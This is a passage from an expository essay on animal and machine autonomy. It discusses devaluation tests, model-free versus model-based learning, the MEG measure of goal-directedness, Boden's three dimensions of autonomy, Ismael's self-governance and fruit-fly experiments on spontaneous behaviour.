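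Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained participants through a game on their phones instead of in a laboratory. Longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had received more training and more rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition alone makes a habit.

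Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the effect of the action instead of the value of the reward. The action that used to earn a reward now prevented it, so a goal-directed person should stop. This test also failed to detect habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a poor devaluation procedure can make goal-directed actions look like habits. For example, a person who still somewhat likes the snack after devaluation has a good reason to keep pressing for it.

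The test therefore gives stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than of habit. If an animal or a person selectively stops working for a spoiled outcome, that is hard to explain unless they know what the action produces. If they keep working, the cause could be habit, but it could also be a lapse of attention or a failure to spoil the outcome properly.

### Stored values and computed values

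Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, has a counterpart to this distinction. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to what happens afterwards. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and works out an action's value when it has to choose.

In a hypothetical experiment, a rat can press one of two levers. The left lever opens a door to a red room and the right lever opens a door to a blue one. Pulling a chain in the red room releases sugar, and pulling one in the blue room releases grain. Sugar is worth 10 to the rat and grain is worth 6. After enough experience, both kinds of learner value the left lever at 10 and the right at 6, so both press the left lever.

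Now the rat falls ill after eating sugar in its home cage, and the value of sugar drops to 0. If the rat is a model-based learner, it knows that the left lever leads to the red room and that the chain there gives sugar, so it immediately values both the lever and the chain at 0. The right lever is still worth 6, so the rat chooses it the next time.

A model-free learner has only its stored numbers, and the illness did not touch them. It updates the value Q of an action after taking it:

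Q ← Q + α(target − Q)

If the action produced food, the target is the food's worth; otherwise, it is the highest stored value in the room the action led to. The learning rate α sets how far the value moves towards the target. If α is ½ and the rat keeps finding sugar in the red room, the values change as follows.

| | Left lever | Chain in red room | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, at once | 0 | 0 | 6 |
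| Model-free, at once | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Model-free, after one trip | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Model-free, after two trips | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Model-free, after three trips | 5 | 1.25 | 6 |

The first trip does not change the left lever's value, because the chain in the red room still has a stored value of 10 when the rat arrives. The drop in value passes back one step at a time, and the rat goes right only on its fourth trip. If the chains delivered nothing, as in the tests with an empty lever, the stored values would also fall, but in the same way whichever food had been spoiled, so a difference between foods in such a test counts as evidence of goal-directed control.

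The same applies when the means change. If someone swaps the two doors and the rat sees this without pressing anything, a model-based learner can revalue both levers immediately, but a model-free learner has to press them first.

The arithmetic shows what a system must do to pass the devaluation test, but whether it describes what happens in brains is less certain. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning were also more sensitive to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to that sensitivity. In an exploratory analysis, the phone-game study instead found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habits. Perez and Dickinson also object that standard models of this kind make goal-directed control depend mainly on the probability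 of reward, which was the same for the ratio-trained and interval-trained rats even though they behaved very differently.

### Scoring a mouse and a thermostat

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a single scale for comparing a rat with a thermostat, which devaluation does not. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much ascribing goals helps with that prediction.

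In their example, a mouse stands between two places where cheese might be, left or right with equal probability. It can smell which side the cheese is on, and it moves towards it 80% of the time. To calculate its score, assume that getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. Then imagine a range of mice that pursue cheese with different degrees of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. The probability that such a mouse makes a given move is proportional to

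exp(β × expected utility of the move)

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. The imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one also succeeds 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. The score is the average log-probability that this prediction gives to the real mouse's moves, minus what a coin-toss prediction would give:

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

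A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. When a system makes several decisions, its score is the sum of the gains in prediction over all of them.

The thermostat can be scored in the same way. Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, the heater can be on or off, and the utility is +1 if the temperature moves towards the setting and −1 if it moves away. A working thermostat always makes the right choice, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. One that is stuck on scores 0, because assuming that it regulates the temperature predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss. The one that the electrician wired to a cooler also scores 0.69, because it always moves the temperature away from the setting. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because consistently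 avoiding an outcome is no more likely to be an accident than consistently achieving it, though they note that a minus sign would mark the difference.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and the strength of that evidence depends on the situation in which it is collected. When they enlarged the target area in a simulated grid with a cliff, an ideal player's score fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score also covers only the circumstances in which the system actually acts. Before the food is spoiled, a rat pressing a lever from habit and a rat pressing it for the sugar could behave identically and so get identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how behaviour changes under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, as devaluation does for rats.

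The score also depends on which variables the utility includes. If the householder changes the dial from day to day and the utility depends on temperature alone, the thermostat seems to aim at 18 degrees on Monday and 22 on Tuesday, and its score drops. If the utility also includes the dial, the thermostat gets a full score for following a setting that someone else chose. MacDermott and colleagues likewise note that when agents take an instruction as part of their input, their goal-directedness shows up fully only if the utility can depend on that instruction.

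### Flexible pursuit of a fixed goal

A more capable machine could pass every test in this section without choosing its own goals. Shakey could choose different actions when a push failed or a plan stopped working, which the thermostat cannot do when someone changes the heater. A robot that also stored the value of each outcome could abandon a job when its operator marked the result as worthless. That robot would respond to the value of outcomes as well as to whether its actions worked, but the operator would still decide what was valuable.

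The rats are a less clear case. The experimenters arranged the illness, but the animals' own bodies turned it into a dislike of sugar. Whether a rat acts intelligently on its likes and dislikes is a separate question from whether those likes and dislikes, which evolution supplied, are its own. Devaluation shows that the rat's pressing serves its current desires, but not whether the rat has any control over them. A system that can change how it pursues its goals but never the goals themselves governs only part of its behaviour.

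## Boden's three dimensions of autonomy

Boden's account of autonomy allows for partial cases, such as a rat that stops working for spoiled food. The rat governs itself in one respect, regardless of where its tastes came from. Boden set out the account in her 1993 report, published in 1996, which also described the dispute over situated robots. She proposed grading the control of a creature's behaviour in three ways.

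The first dimension is how indirect a creature's responses are. A direct response depends only on the present state of the world, while an indirect one is mediated by inner mechanisms that depend partly on the creature's past. The second is how far the creature generated those mechanisms itself rather than having them imposed from outside. The third is how far it can reflect on the mechanisms, or selectively change them, to suit its general interests or the current problem. Boden only numbers the dimensions, but they can be called indirectness, self-generation and reflection.

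### Experience, flocks and evolved robots

Indirectness resembles the difference between a reactive system and one with internal state, but Boden treats it as a scale. A robot with one bit of memory ranks just above the bottom. A creature ranks much higher if its experience has largely shaped how it responds, and Boden adds that its behaviour will look more "individual" the more its past differs from that of others. For example, two rats from one litter may respond differently to a lever that delivers sugar if sugar once made one of them ill.

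The inner mechanisms may or may not include an explicit representation of a goal. Researchers disagreed in 1993 about whether animals have such representations. Boden set the dispute aside as irrelevant, because a response is indirect if the past affects it, whatever form the record of that past takes.

Boden's main example of self-generation is a computer animation described in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987). Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path, so he gave every simulated bird, or Boid, the same three rules in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. Each Boid responds only to what is near it, yet together the Boids move as a flock. Boden points out that when a flock meets a tall building, it divides, flows round both sides and joins up again. None of the rules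 refers to the flock as a whole or to dividing and rejoining. She calls such behaviour emergent, in contrast to behaviour that a designer specified in advance.

Her other example comes from her Sussex colleagues Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Philip Husbands, who evolved insect-like robots in simulation. Each robot had eyes, whiskers and a small neural network connecting them to its movements. If a task did not require whiskers, their links to the network might disappear over the generations, and the eyes might take over the units the whiskers had used. If one eye was enough, the other could lose its connection too. The position of the eyes and their angle of view could also evolve. At intervals, the team rewired a real robot to match the latest simulated design, let it roam, and fed its successes and failures back into the simulation. Because no engineer chose the one-eyed design, this work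 partly answers the complaint that engineers craft situated robots by hand.

### Why artificial insects cannot help with reflection

Many people regard conscious deliberation as the crux of human autonomy. Boden accepts this for the sake of argument, though she lists reasons to doubt it. Social psychologists had gathered evidence that conscious thoughts matter less than we like to think, and some neuroscientists doubted that conscious intentions direct what we do. People also often see unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom. (Harry Frankfurt, among other philosophers, had made a person's ability to stand back from their own desires central to what a person is.)

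Boden writes that on this dimension "Ants, and artificial ants, are irrelevant." She holds that consciousness involves reflection at one level on processes at a lower level. A robot that acts well because its body suits its surroundings does not need such a higher level, and evolving the robot does not supply one. An evolutionary algorithm modifies mechanisms selectively, and Boden allows that something broadly similar may happen in human minds. But mutation and selection imitate biological evolution, not a person thinking over what to do. In the Sussex experiments, the changes also came between generations, so no single robot revised its own wiring.

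Boden did not expect more from connectionism, the branch of AI that models thought with networks of simple units working in parallel. She reports that even connectionists widely agreed that conscious thought proceeds in sequence, more as a conventional computer works. She was judging the research of the time, when ideas about how such networks might deliberate were still sketchy.

Boden found the best help in classical AI, whose programs had long worked on problems at several levels, settling the outline of a plan before its details. She also drew on developmental psychology, where some researchers thought that flexible self-control comes from repeatedly redescribing one's own skills at a higher level. So in her view, the planning robots that situated roboticists dismissed as puppets came closer to reflection than the situated robots did.

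Boden's ideal of autonomy draws on each camp. She concludes that an individual is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from inner mechanisms that it generated itself and that are peculiar to it, provided these mechanisms respond well to the particular situation and the individual can still modify them in light of wider concerns.

### A buzz-word that nobody had made clear

Boden returned to the subject fifteen years later, in her introduction to a special issue of the journal *BioSystems*. In *Autonomy: What is it?* (Boden, 2008), she wrote that autonomy had become "a buzz-word" in artificial life research and that people generally regarded it as "a Good Thing". The concept was still unclear, and the issue was meant to clarify it, but she warned readers not to expect the issue's clarifications to be equivalent, or even consistent with one another.

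*What is autonomy?* (Baxter, 2008) reports that the editorial restates the three dimensions as aspects of independence and again treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The editorial also defends classical AI, which many artificial life researchers had mocked, for theoretical successes in describing agency that their own focus on lower-level processes had not matched.

Froese and colleagues agree with Boden that autonomy has dimensions and degrees, but they prefer two dimensions, behavioural and constitutive. They call her description of the autonomous individual "a good guideline", but point out that researchers still need precise criteria for measuring the degrees, so placing real systems on her dimensions depends on judgement.

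### Six systems compared

The grades below run from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). They are rough, and they apply Boden's definitions mostly to cases she did not discuss.

| System | Indirectness | Self-generation | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | 0: air temperature and dial settle what it does | 0: the manufacturer fixed its rule | 0: it cannot alter the rule |
| Boid | 1: its speed and heading carry over from moment to moment | 0: Reynolds wrote its rules | 0: it cannot alter the rules |
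| Bacterium | 1: its receptors keep a record of the last few seconds | 1: it builds its own receptors, but to an inherited pattern | 0: it resets its sensitivity automatically |
| Rat | 2: lessons from weeks ago affect what it does | 2: its own experience adds a good deal to what it inherited | 1: it drops an action when it comes to dislike the outcome |
| Adult human | 3: a lifetime of memories and plans affects each choice | 3: people invent methods, habits and projects | 3: people can examine a plan or a habit and decide to change it |
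| Traditional chess program | 1: it keeps a few facts about the game, such as whether the king has moved | 0: programmers wrote its search and its scoring of positions | 1: it drafts and discards lines of play, but cannot question the scoring |

The bacterium scores 0 for reflection only on a strict reading of Boden's words. She counts mechanisms that a creature can selectively modify, and the bacterium does modify its receptors, but in the same way whatever else is going on. If that were enough, any system with memory would count as reflecting, because new experience changes how it responds. On the strict reading, the modification must depend on some wider interest of the creature, as when a rat's illness changes how hard it works at a lever.

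Boden's definition of indirectness combines two things that usually go together, inner processing and dependence on the past. The chess program has much more of the first than of the second. It may examine millions of positions before it moves, but if two games reach the same position by different routes, a simple program will choose the same move in both. Boden says the important contrast is with a response "largely influenced by the creature's experience", which justifies the program's low grade for indirectness. Someone who cared more about inner processing would grade it higher.

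Suppose one system is at least as autonomous as another if its grade is at least as high on every dimension. Then the order from most to least autonomous is human, rat, bacterium, Boid, thermostat. The chess program ranks between the rat and the Boid, but it can't be ranked against the bacterium, which has a higher grade on self-generation and a lower one on reflection. Because some pairs can't be ranked, mathematicians would call this a partial order.

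Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each dimension matters. If the weights are w₁ for indirectness, w₂ for self-generation and w₃ for reflection, the totals are

bacterium: (1 × w₁) + (1 × w₂) + (0 × w₃) = w₁ + w₂

chess program: (1 × w₁) + (0 × w₂) + (1 × w₃) = w₁ + w₃

The bacterium ranks higher if w₂ is larger than w₃ and lower if it is smaller. Boden gives no weights, and adding the grades is dubious anyway, because the step from 0 to 1 may not be the same size on every dimension.

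Shakey and the wall-following robot that Ziemke and Thieme evolved also can't be ranked against each other. Shakey does better on indirectness and reflection because it could store and revise its plans, while the wall-follower does better on self-generation because nobody wrote its rule. The situated roboticists and their opponents each focused on a dimension on which the robots they favoured did well, so their dispute could last without either side getting its facts wrong.

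### Whether indirectness and self-generation are the same thing

For Boden, self-generation concerns whether behaviour emerged from self-organising processes or whether a designer deliberately prefigured it. This is her reply to the obvious objection that self-generation is the same dimension as indirectness, since a creature would seem to have generated any mechanism that its own experience has shaped.

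Indirectness and self-generation are separate dimensions, because a system can have either without the other. The corridor robot stores one bit when it passes a light, so its response depends on its past, but an engineer can plan both outcomes before switching it on. A robot that stored thousands of facts about its past, each for a use its designers had foreseen, would rate high on indirectness and low on self-generation. The evolved wall-follower is the opposite case, since it has no memory and nobody designed its rule.

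These two dimensions are distinct, as Boden says, only if the history that counts towards indirectness is the individual's own. If a thousand generations of selection also counted, the wall-follower's rule would be as much a product of history as anything a rat has learned, and the two dimensions would begin to overlap. Boden's phrase "the creature's previous history" seems to exclude the history of its ancestors.

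Her reply also leaves out influences that are neither self-organisation nor design. A trainer who controlled every meal and every lever in a rat's life would impose habits on it about as thoroughly as a programmer could, even though nobody designed the rat to have them. Evolution is another such influence. No engineer wrote the wall-follower's rule, but the robot did not generate it either, because the rule was in place before the robot first moved. Boden's "self-generation" is therefore often only the absence of a designer.

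The designer still has some influence in artificial evolution. *Anonymity and Evolutionary Art* (Boden, 2011) discusses a project by the artist Paul Brown, who had tried for forty years to make computer art that nobody could recognise as his. His team tried to evolve small wheeled robots that draw lines with a pen. Since random mutations would produce the robots' circuits, the drawings might not show his personal style. But somebody has to choose the fitness function, the rule that determines which robots breed, and Boden calls this the project's Achilles' heel. For example, if the team wanted robots that preferred the shiny lines of a silver pen, they would have to write shininess into the fitness function, because no robot naturally prefers it.

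If Brown managed to use only criteria that please nearly everyone, the drawings would show no trace of him in particular, but they would still reflect human judgement about what is worth drawing. Boden considers that "a distinct embarrassment" for anyone who wants to give the robots all the credit. She also mentions an earlier experiment in which robots evolved an entirely new sensory capacity because of physical facts the experimenters had not noticed. A change like that could give the drawing robots a style Brown had never imagined, but the style would last only if he approved of it or it scored well on a fitness function developed under his direction.

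She is discussing artistic credit there, but her argument also applies to autonomy. Evolution can produce the details of a robot's wiring without its makers specifying them, even though the makers still choose the standard for selecting it. A single grade for self-generation doesn't distinguish between the origin of the details and the origin of the standard.

### Whether a flock generates its own behaviour

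Boden's use of the Boids has a similar weakness. She defines self-generation in terms of the mechanisms that control behaviour, but in Reynolds's animation the behaviour emerges from mechanisms he wrote himself. He compares the animator's job with this approach to that of a theatrical director, who shapes a performance indirectly by instructing the actors.

Reynolds could not foresee how a simulation would go. He enjoyed the surprises until deadlines approached, when he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" But a designer's surprise is poor evidence that a system governs itself, because faulty software often surprises its programmers and we do not consider it more autonomous for that.

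Boden's stronger argument starts from creatures that can perceive emergent patterns. If some birds evolved the ability to recognise a flock as a flock, they could follow new rules, such as joining the largest flock in sight. Following these rules would produce larger patterns, which later creatures might learn to recognise in turn. The more levels such a hierarchy has, she says, the less directly the environment influences behaviour, and the more autonomous the behaviour is.

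But to an individual bird, the flock is part of the environment. A bird that flies towards the largest flock in view may be just as reactive as one that keeps its distance from its neighbour. Only the population as a whole could be said to have become more independent of its surroundings, because its members now respond more to one another and less to the terrain. The philosopher Jenann Ismael took up the question of whether this makes the population a system that governs itself, or only one with a lot of internal activity.

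### The shoal and the ship

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, distinguishes two ways a system of many parts can behave as a unit. In *self-organisation*, order emerges from parts that each follow their own rules, with nothing in charge. In *self-governance*, the system collects information from its parts, combines it with what it has stored and uses the result to guide the whole. She uses self-governance as a technical term with a narrower meaning than autonomy.

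Slime moulds self-organise. Their cells usually live singly, but when food runs short they release a chemical called cAMP, which makes the cells it reaches release more of it. The cAMP concentrations form a spiral, and each cell moves towards the highest concentration nearby. The cells all gather at the centre without any one of them calling the others, and there they build a stalk with a cap that spreads spores. In a laser, the atoms emit light out of step until the light in the cavity is strong enough to bring them into step. Both cases involve a loop in which the parts jointly produce a field (of cAMP or light) that then controls them.

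Ismael models self-governance on a ship, including its crew and instruments. Sailors take sightings and readings, which the officers use to mark the ship's position on a map. The officers compare this position with the destination, choose a direction and send orders to the people who set the sails and rudder. The ship moves, the sightings change and the cycle repeats. None of the crew has the whole plan in mind, and Ismael supposes that even the officers only partly understand their tools. On her account, then, a system can govern itself without a little captain inside it. The map is central to this process, and it could equally be a file spread across several computers.

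The difference matters when circumstances change quickly. Ismael describes a system by its *response function*, the rule that pairs each stimulus with a response. In the notation for internal state, a(t) = f(x(t), s(t)), fixing the state s gives one response function, and changing s gives another. A shoal of fish responds in much the same way to the same conditions from one moment to the next. Some systems change their response functions through conditioning, but this takes repeated exposure to the stimulus, which is too slow for an animal whose location changes every second. On the ship, the right sail setting for a given wind changes as soon as the officers move the ship's mark on the map.

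The rat that pressed the lever less for spoiled sugar did something comparable, but with values instead of places. A model-free learner would have needed more trips to the lever before it pressed less, so it belongs with the systems that Ismael says merely respond to conditioning.

Her distinction explains what the flock lacks. Nothing in it combines what its members detect. A Boid at the edge may be the only one close enough to an obstacle to respond to it, and the others are affected only as its change in movement passes from neighbour to neighbour. On the ship, one lookout's report can change the orders for everyone. The flock's formation is spontaneous, but nothing uses information about the flock to decide where it should go. This seems a good reason not to count emergence alone as self-government.

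However, Ismael's distinction cannot replace Boden's self-generation. Ismael says that self-governing systems form goals, but her examples include missiles that navigate by GPS, and someone else chooses a missile's target. Pooling information makes a system better at steering itself without making it the source of where it is steering. (She does rule out one kind of outside control. The model must keep affecting the system and being affected by it, unlike a clockmaker who builds a clock and leaves.)

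*On Being Someone* (Ismael, 2014), a later essay, adds the requirement that a self-governing system have a standpoint from which it weighs competing claims and judges what is best for it as a whole. These claims come from drives and appetites in a person, and from citizens' desires in a democracy. A missile with a single target has no competing claims to weigh. This weighing is close to Boden's reflection, which faces the difficulty that most of what people do involves no deliberation at the time. Ismael removes the difficulty by counting such routines as our own if we could bring them under deliberate control, which most people can do with their walking but not with their digestion.

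Very little of a self-governing system's behaviour needs to pass through its centre. Ismael accepts that self-organisation is faster and uses fewer resources, and that the heartbeat, the immune system and much of balance depend on it. In her view, Brooks's robots show that a collection of reflexes can respond quickly in many environments, but they could not carry out complicated long-term plans without something like the map. This supports Boden's judgement that artificial insects leave out part of what people mean by autonomy, for a reason that does not depend on consciousness.

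### Unpredictability

Boden argues that a mechanism need not be predictable. This answers the many people who associate autonomy with being hard to predict and fear that AI, by treating the mind as a mechanism, makes human beings predictable. Some neural networks include random processes and work better for it. Even a process with no randomness may be impossible to predict except by letting it run. She thinks many human choices are like this, so we sometimes find out what we will choose only by choosing.

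A short calculation shows how a fixed rule can defeat prediction. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply

x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t))

The first step gives 0.6400 when the starting number is 0.2000 and 0.6402 when it is 0.2001. After thirteen steps, however, the two sequences have reached about 0.0002 and 0.7434. Someone who had measured the starting number to three decimal places could not have predicted where the sequence would be by then.

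This answers the fear, but it gives no reason to count unpredictability as a further dimension of autonomy. An engineer could connect a heater to the rule above so that it switched on whenever x was over a half. The heater would be much harder to predict than a thermostat, but no better at governing itself. The computer artist Karl Sims wrote a program that breeds pictures by mutating the small programs that generate them. Boden reports that Sims often could not explain why a picture looked the way it did, even with its program in front of him. The results were surprising, but their direction came from outside the program, because a person at the screen chose which pictures would breed.

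Ismael ties unpredictability more closely to self-governance. She calls people "wild cards" because their reactions to information depend on so many internal variables. On her reading, the behaviour of Simon's ant cannot be more complex than its surroundings. She acknowledges that this does not provide a test. A random system's behaviour can also be more complex than its stimulus, and nobody has a neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is.

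Her argument does support the narrower claim that a self-governing system is hard to predict from its present input alone, which is already part of indirectness. Someone who also knows the system's past and aims may predict it quite easily. For example, a stranger who sees an official being offered a bribe may have no idea what she will do, but a friend who knows how strongly she feels about corruption can be almost certain that she will refuse.

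## Behaviour that starts without an outside cue

The official's refusal has an obvious cue, the bribe she was just offered, but much of what animals do has none. A fly in a bare room keeps changing direction, and a child who has been playing quietly jumps up and runs off. The lack of an obvious cue may not be enough to separate self-governance from reaction, though it is natural to think that a reactive system waits for something to happen while an autonomous one starts things itself.

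The German neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg defended a similar view for decades. When he joined a research institute in Tübingen in the late 1960s, his colleagues studied flies as control systems. They showed a fly a stimulus, measured how it turned, and tried to build a model that would predict its movements from anything it might see. Brembs, in *The Importance of Being Active* (2008), reports that several findings turned Heisenberg against this approach. One was that flies kept varying their movements when nothing around them changed. This finding alone did not rule out the approach, since a machine with random internal noise would do the same.

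### A fly in a white drum

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tested whether noise was enough to explain spontaneous behaviour. They glued each fruit fly by its head and thorax to a hook, so that it could beat its wings but not rotate, and hung it in the middle of a white drum evenly lit from behind. For 30 minutes, a meter recorded how hard the fly was trying to turn left or right.

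Fruit flies change course in abrupt turns, which appear in a tethered fly as brief spikes of turning force. In free flight, each turn changes what the fly sees, so an observer cannot tell whether the next turn is a response to the new view. Thirteen flies flew in the blank drum, where nothing they did changed their view. Two comparison groups of 13 could rotate their drum by trying to turn. The drum wall had a single black stripe for one group and a uniform pattern of dashes for the other.

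The flies in the blank drum kept turning for the full half-hour. Maye and colleagues measured the intervals between turns and compared them with a series of increasingly complex random models.

The simplest was a Poisson process, in which the chance of a turn is the same at every moment whatever has happened before. Suppose a fly makes 300 turns in 30 minutes, the fewest the researchers accepted, so that the average interval is six seconds. The probability of an interval longer than t seconds is then

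P(interval > t) = e^(−t/6)

For t = 30 this is about 0.007, so about two of the 300 intervals should last more than 30 seconds. Real flies had too many long intervals to fit a curve of this shape, and all three groups were significantly further from perfect randomness than computer-generated sequences from the model.

A Cox process lets the rate of turning vary at random as well. The researchers built one from the rates of the blank-drum flies, and it reproduced the excess of long intervals but not the order of the intervals. They measured how much structure there was in the order of each sequence before and after shuffling it 1,000 times. Shuffling made no significant difference to the Cox sequences. The flies' sequences gave values that shuffled ones seldom matched, so the length of one interval depended partly on the intervals around it.

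The most elaborate model was a cascade of ten random processes, each setting the pace of the next, which gives the output a kind of memory. To test it, the researchers added up successive intervals and measured how fast the fluctuations F in the running total grew with the number of intervals, t:

F(t) ∝ t^α

If the intervals are unrelated, α is ½, so the fluctuations double when the number of intervals quadruples. α differed from ½ in all three groups of flies (p < 0.001). For the cascade, α differed from ½ only when the links between its levels were nonlinear, and even then by less than for the blank-drum flies.

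Finally, Maye and colleagues used half of each record to forecast the other half. Giving more weight to past moments that resembled the present one improved the forecasts slightly for the intervals and more clearly for the raw turning force. This improvement is a sign of a nonlinear process, like the rule 4x(1 − x), under which two nearly equal numbers soon diverged. The researchers concluded that circuits in the fly's brain, which they call an initiator, generate the turns by operating in an unstable state.

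Their attempt to build such an initiator was less successful. They simulated an agent with three linked nonlinear generators, one to activate turning and one for each direction. When they tuned its behaviour to resemble a fly's, the nonlinear signature disappeared, and it returned only when they made the agent too unstable to resemble a fly. They took this as evidence that nonlinear parts are not enough without instability.

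The experiment is strong evidence that the fly is not a reactive system. With constant input, a reactive system that draws random numbers is equally likely to act at every moment, roughly as in a Poisson process. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity*, a later re-analysis of the same recordings with different measures, also found little randomness.

The evidence for a dedicated initiator is weaker. The Cox model drew each new rate independently of the last, so a fly whose rate drifted slowly as it tired could also have failed the shuffling test. The psychologist David Gilden pointed out in Science News' *Fly Moves* that many biological and physical systems, including traffic flow, have a similar fractal structure. That structure alone therefore doesn't show that a system governs itself.

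### The same stimulus at different times

Flies also respond differently to the same stimulus at different times. A fly normally turns along with a moving pattern, which helps it keep a straight course. But if it always did this, the reflex would undo every voluntary turn, because turning makes the scene appear to move the other way. *Embrace the uncertainty* (2025), an essay on Heisenberg's work, explains that a fly briefly suppresses its motion vision when it makes a voluntary turn. Its sensitivity to motion is also low at rest, higher when it walks and highest in flight. Some of the nearly one thousand neurons that run from the central brain to the visual areas adjust this sensitivity, but the function of most is unknown.

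Such an effect can last much longer than a turn. In *An internal expectation guides Drosophila egg-laying decisions* (Vijayan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), flies explored surfaces of differing quality. Visiting the best surface typically inhibited egg-laying on the others for many minutes, so a fly that had visited it could reject a surface that a fly without that experience would accept.

*Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* compared flies that could control electric shocks with partners that could not. The flies without control later walked more slowly and took longer to escape towards a light. The researchers could not prove conclusively that lack of control caused all of these changes, but a fly's response to the light clearly depended on its earlier experience.

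### Output first, response second

Heisenberg set out his general argument in a 2009 essay in *Nature*, which the website Information Philosopher quotes at length. Brembs developed it further in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010). The argument is that animals produce varied behaviour without waiting for a stimulus, and their brains regulate this variety, so it is more than noise. They then register the result of each movement and repeat the ones that turn out well. On this view, the brain acts first and much of what the animal senses afterwards is the effect of that action, so it is a mistake to describe the brain as a device for turning input into output.

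Heisenberg saw the same pattern in the tumbles and runs of *E. coli*. BioEdge quotes his conclusion that people are free insofar as their behaviour is "self-initiated and adaptive". In *Do flies have free will?* (2007), the science writer Philip Ball objected that free will is not a scientific concept. But the argument is also about self-governance, and biologists can check each of its steps.

### How long ago the cue was

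The blank drum experiment is the main evidence for the claim that behaviour starts without a stimulus. Some of Brembs's other examples include a stimulus. Given the same electrical pulse, an isolated leech nervous system sometimes produces the pattern for swimming and sometimes the pattern for crawling. The geneticist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube with a light at the other and found that some ran to the light and some did not. When he separated the two groups and tested them again, the same percentage of each group ran to the light.

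A reactive system with a built-in random choice would produce the same result that Benzer found, though he said that each fly "will make its own decision". The blank-drum experiment is better evidence because the order of the turns contradicts that explanation.

The fly in the drum still received input, though that input was constant. It was stuck to a hook in bright light, and Maye and colleagues assume that it was highly motivated to escape. Its turning may have been one long response to captivity, in which its nervous system determined when each turn came.

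The cue may also have come earlier. A fly that has left the best egg-laying surface will refuse a good one, and an observer who arrives after it left will see no reason for the refusal. In the corridor task, someone who sees only the junction might think that the robot with one bit of memory chose a direction for itself, although the earlier light determined it. An experimenter can hold the surroundings constant for half an hour but cannot remove the effects of what happened to the animal before. The flies in the drum, for example, had been chilled, glued and kept alone overnight.

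Brembs counts an animal as the agent behind a behaviour if no outside cause is sufficient to produce that behaviour. The robot at the junction meets this test if only present causes count, but not if all past causes do. It is doubtful whether any animal would meet the stricter version either, since none chose its genes or its early surroundings. Calling an action spontaneous is therefore informative only if we say how far back we have looked for a cue.

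### Noise that a brain controls

Radium emits particles without any cue, and no amount of knowledge about its past would let a physicist predict when the next one will appear. It would do better than a fly on any test for spontaneity, but it does not govern itself. A random event inside an animal is not self-governance either. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, argues that an action caused by such an event does not properly belong to the agent. Brembs agrees that chance alone is not freedom, and gives the example of epileptic convulsions, for which nobody would hold a person responsible.

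There is good evidence that the brain regulates its own variability. Most animals behave more variably in new situations. When researchers silenced certain neurons in the central brain of walking flies, the flies' bouts of activity lost their characteristic timing. Maye and colleagues also found that, in the drum with a uniform pattern, the mix of short and long intervals was close to the one that in theory works best for finding scarce, randomly scattered targets.

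Brembs explains why evolution would favour this. Many fish respond to a sudden pressure change on one side by bending into a C and darting the other way. The tentacled snake exploits this reflex by startling the fish with a part of its body further back, so that the fish darts into the snake's mouth. A cockroach is harder to trap because the exact angle at which it runs away from a puff of air varies unpredictably.

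An animal can benefit from variability in its behaviour without governing it. If the cockroach's angle is random within a range that evolution has fixed, for example, the cockroach does not direct the randomness that helps it. *Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) includes access to unpredictability and the ability to tune it as separate items in its list of capacities that free will needs. Self-governance depends on whether the animal can make its behaviour more or less variable, or shift it in a new direction, when it has reason to.

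### Keeping what works

The strongest evidence for behaviour that starts without an outside cue is that flies learn from the results of their own movements. In one experiment, an infrared beam heated a tethered fly whenever it tried to turn in one direction, such as right. No signal indicated which movement was responsible, so the fly had to try different ones. After eight minutes of training, flies kept avoiding the punished direction even when the heat was permanently off.

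Heisenberg also reversed the normal link between a fly's turning and what it sees, so that trying to turn towards a stripe drove the stripe further away. The fly's inborn reflex now made steering harder, and at first the stripe spun wildly. After 40 to 50 minutes, the flies learned to hold it in front of them. A mutant strain that lacked the reflex steered equally well with the normal and the reversed link. Flies also avoid headings on which the scene moves regardless of what they do, which Brembs takes as a sign that control is rewarding in itself.

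In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023), flies divided their choices between options in proportion to the rewards they had received from each. A fly that had received three-quarters of its rewards from one option would choose it about three-quarters of the time.

These results show that spontaneous movement has a role in self-governance that the radium's emissions do not, because it lets the fly discover which of its movements stop the heat. An animal that only reacted in fixed ways could not discover this. But a model-free learner could, so the experiments do not show that the fly knows what its movements lead to. Showing that would require something like the devaluation test.

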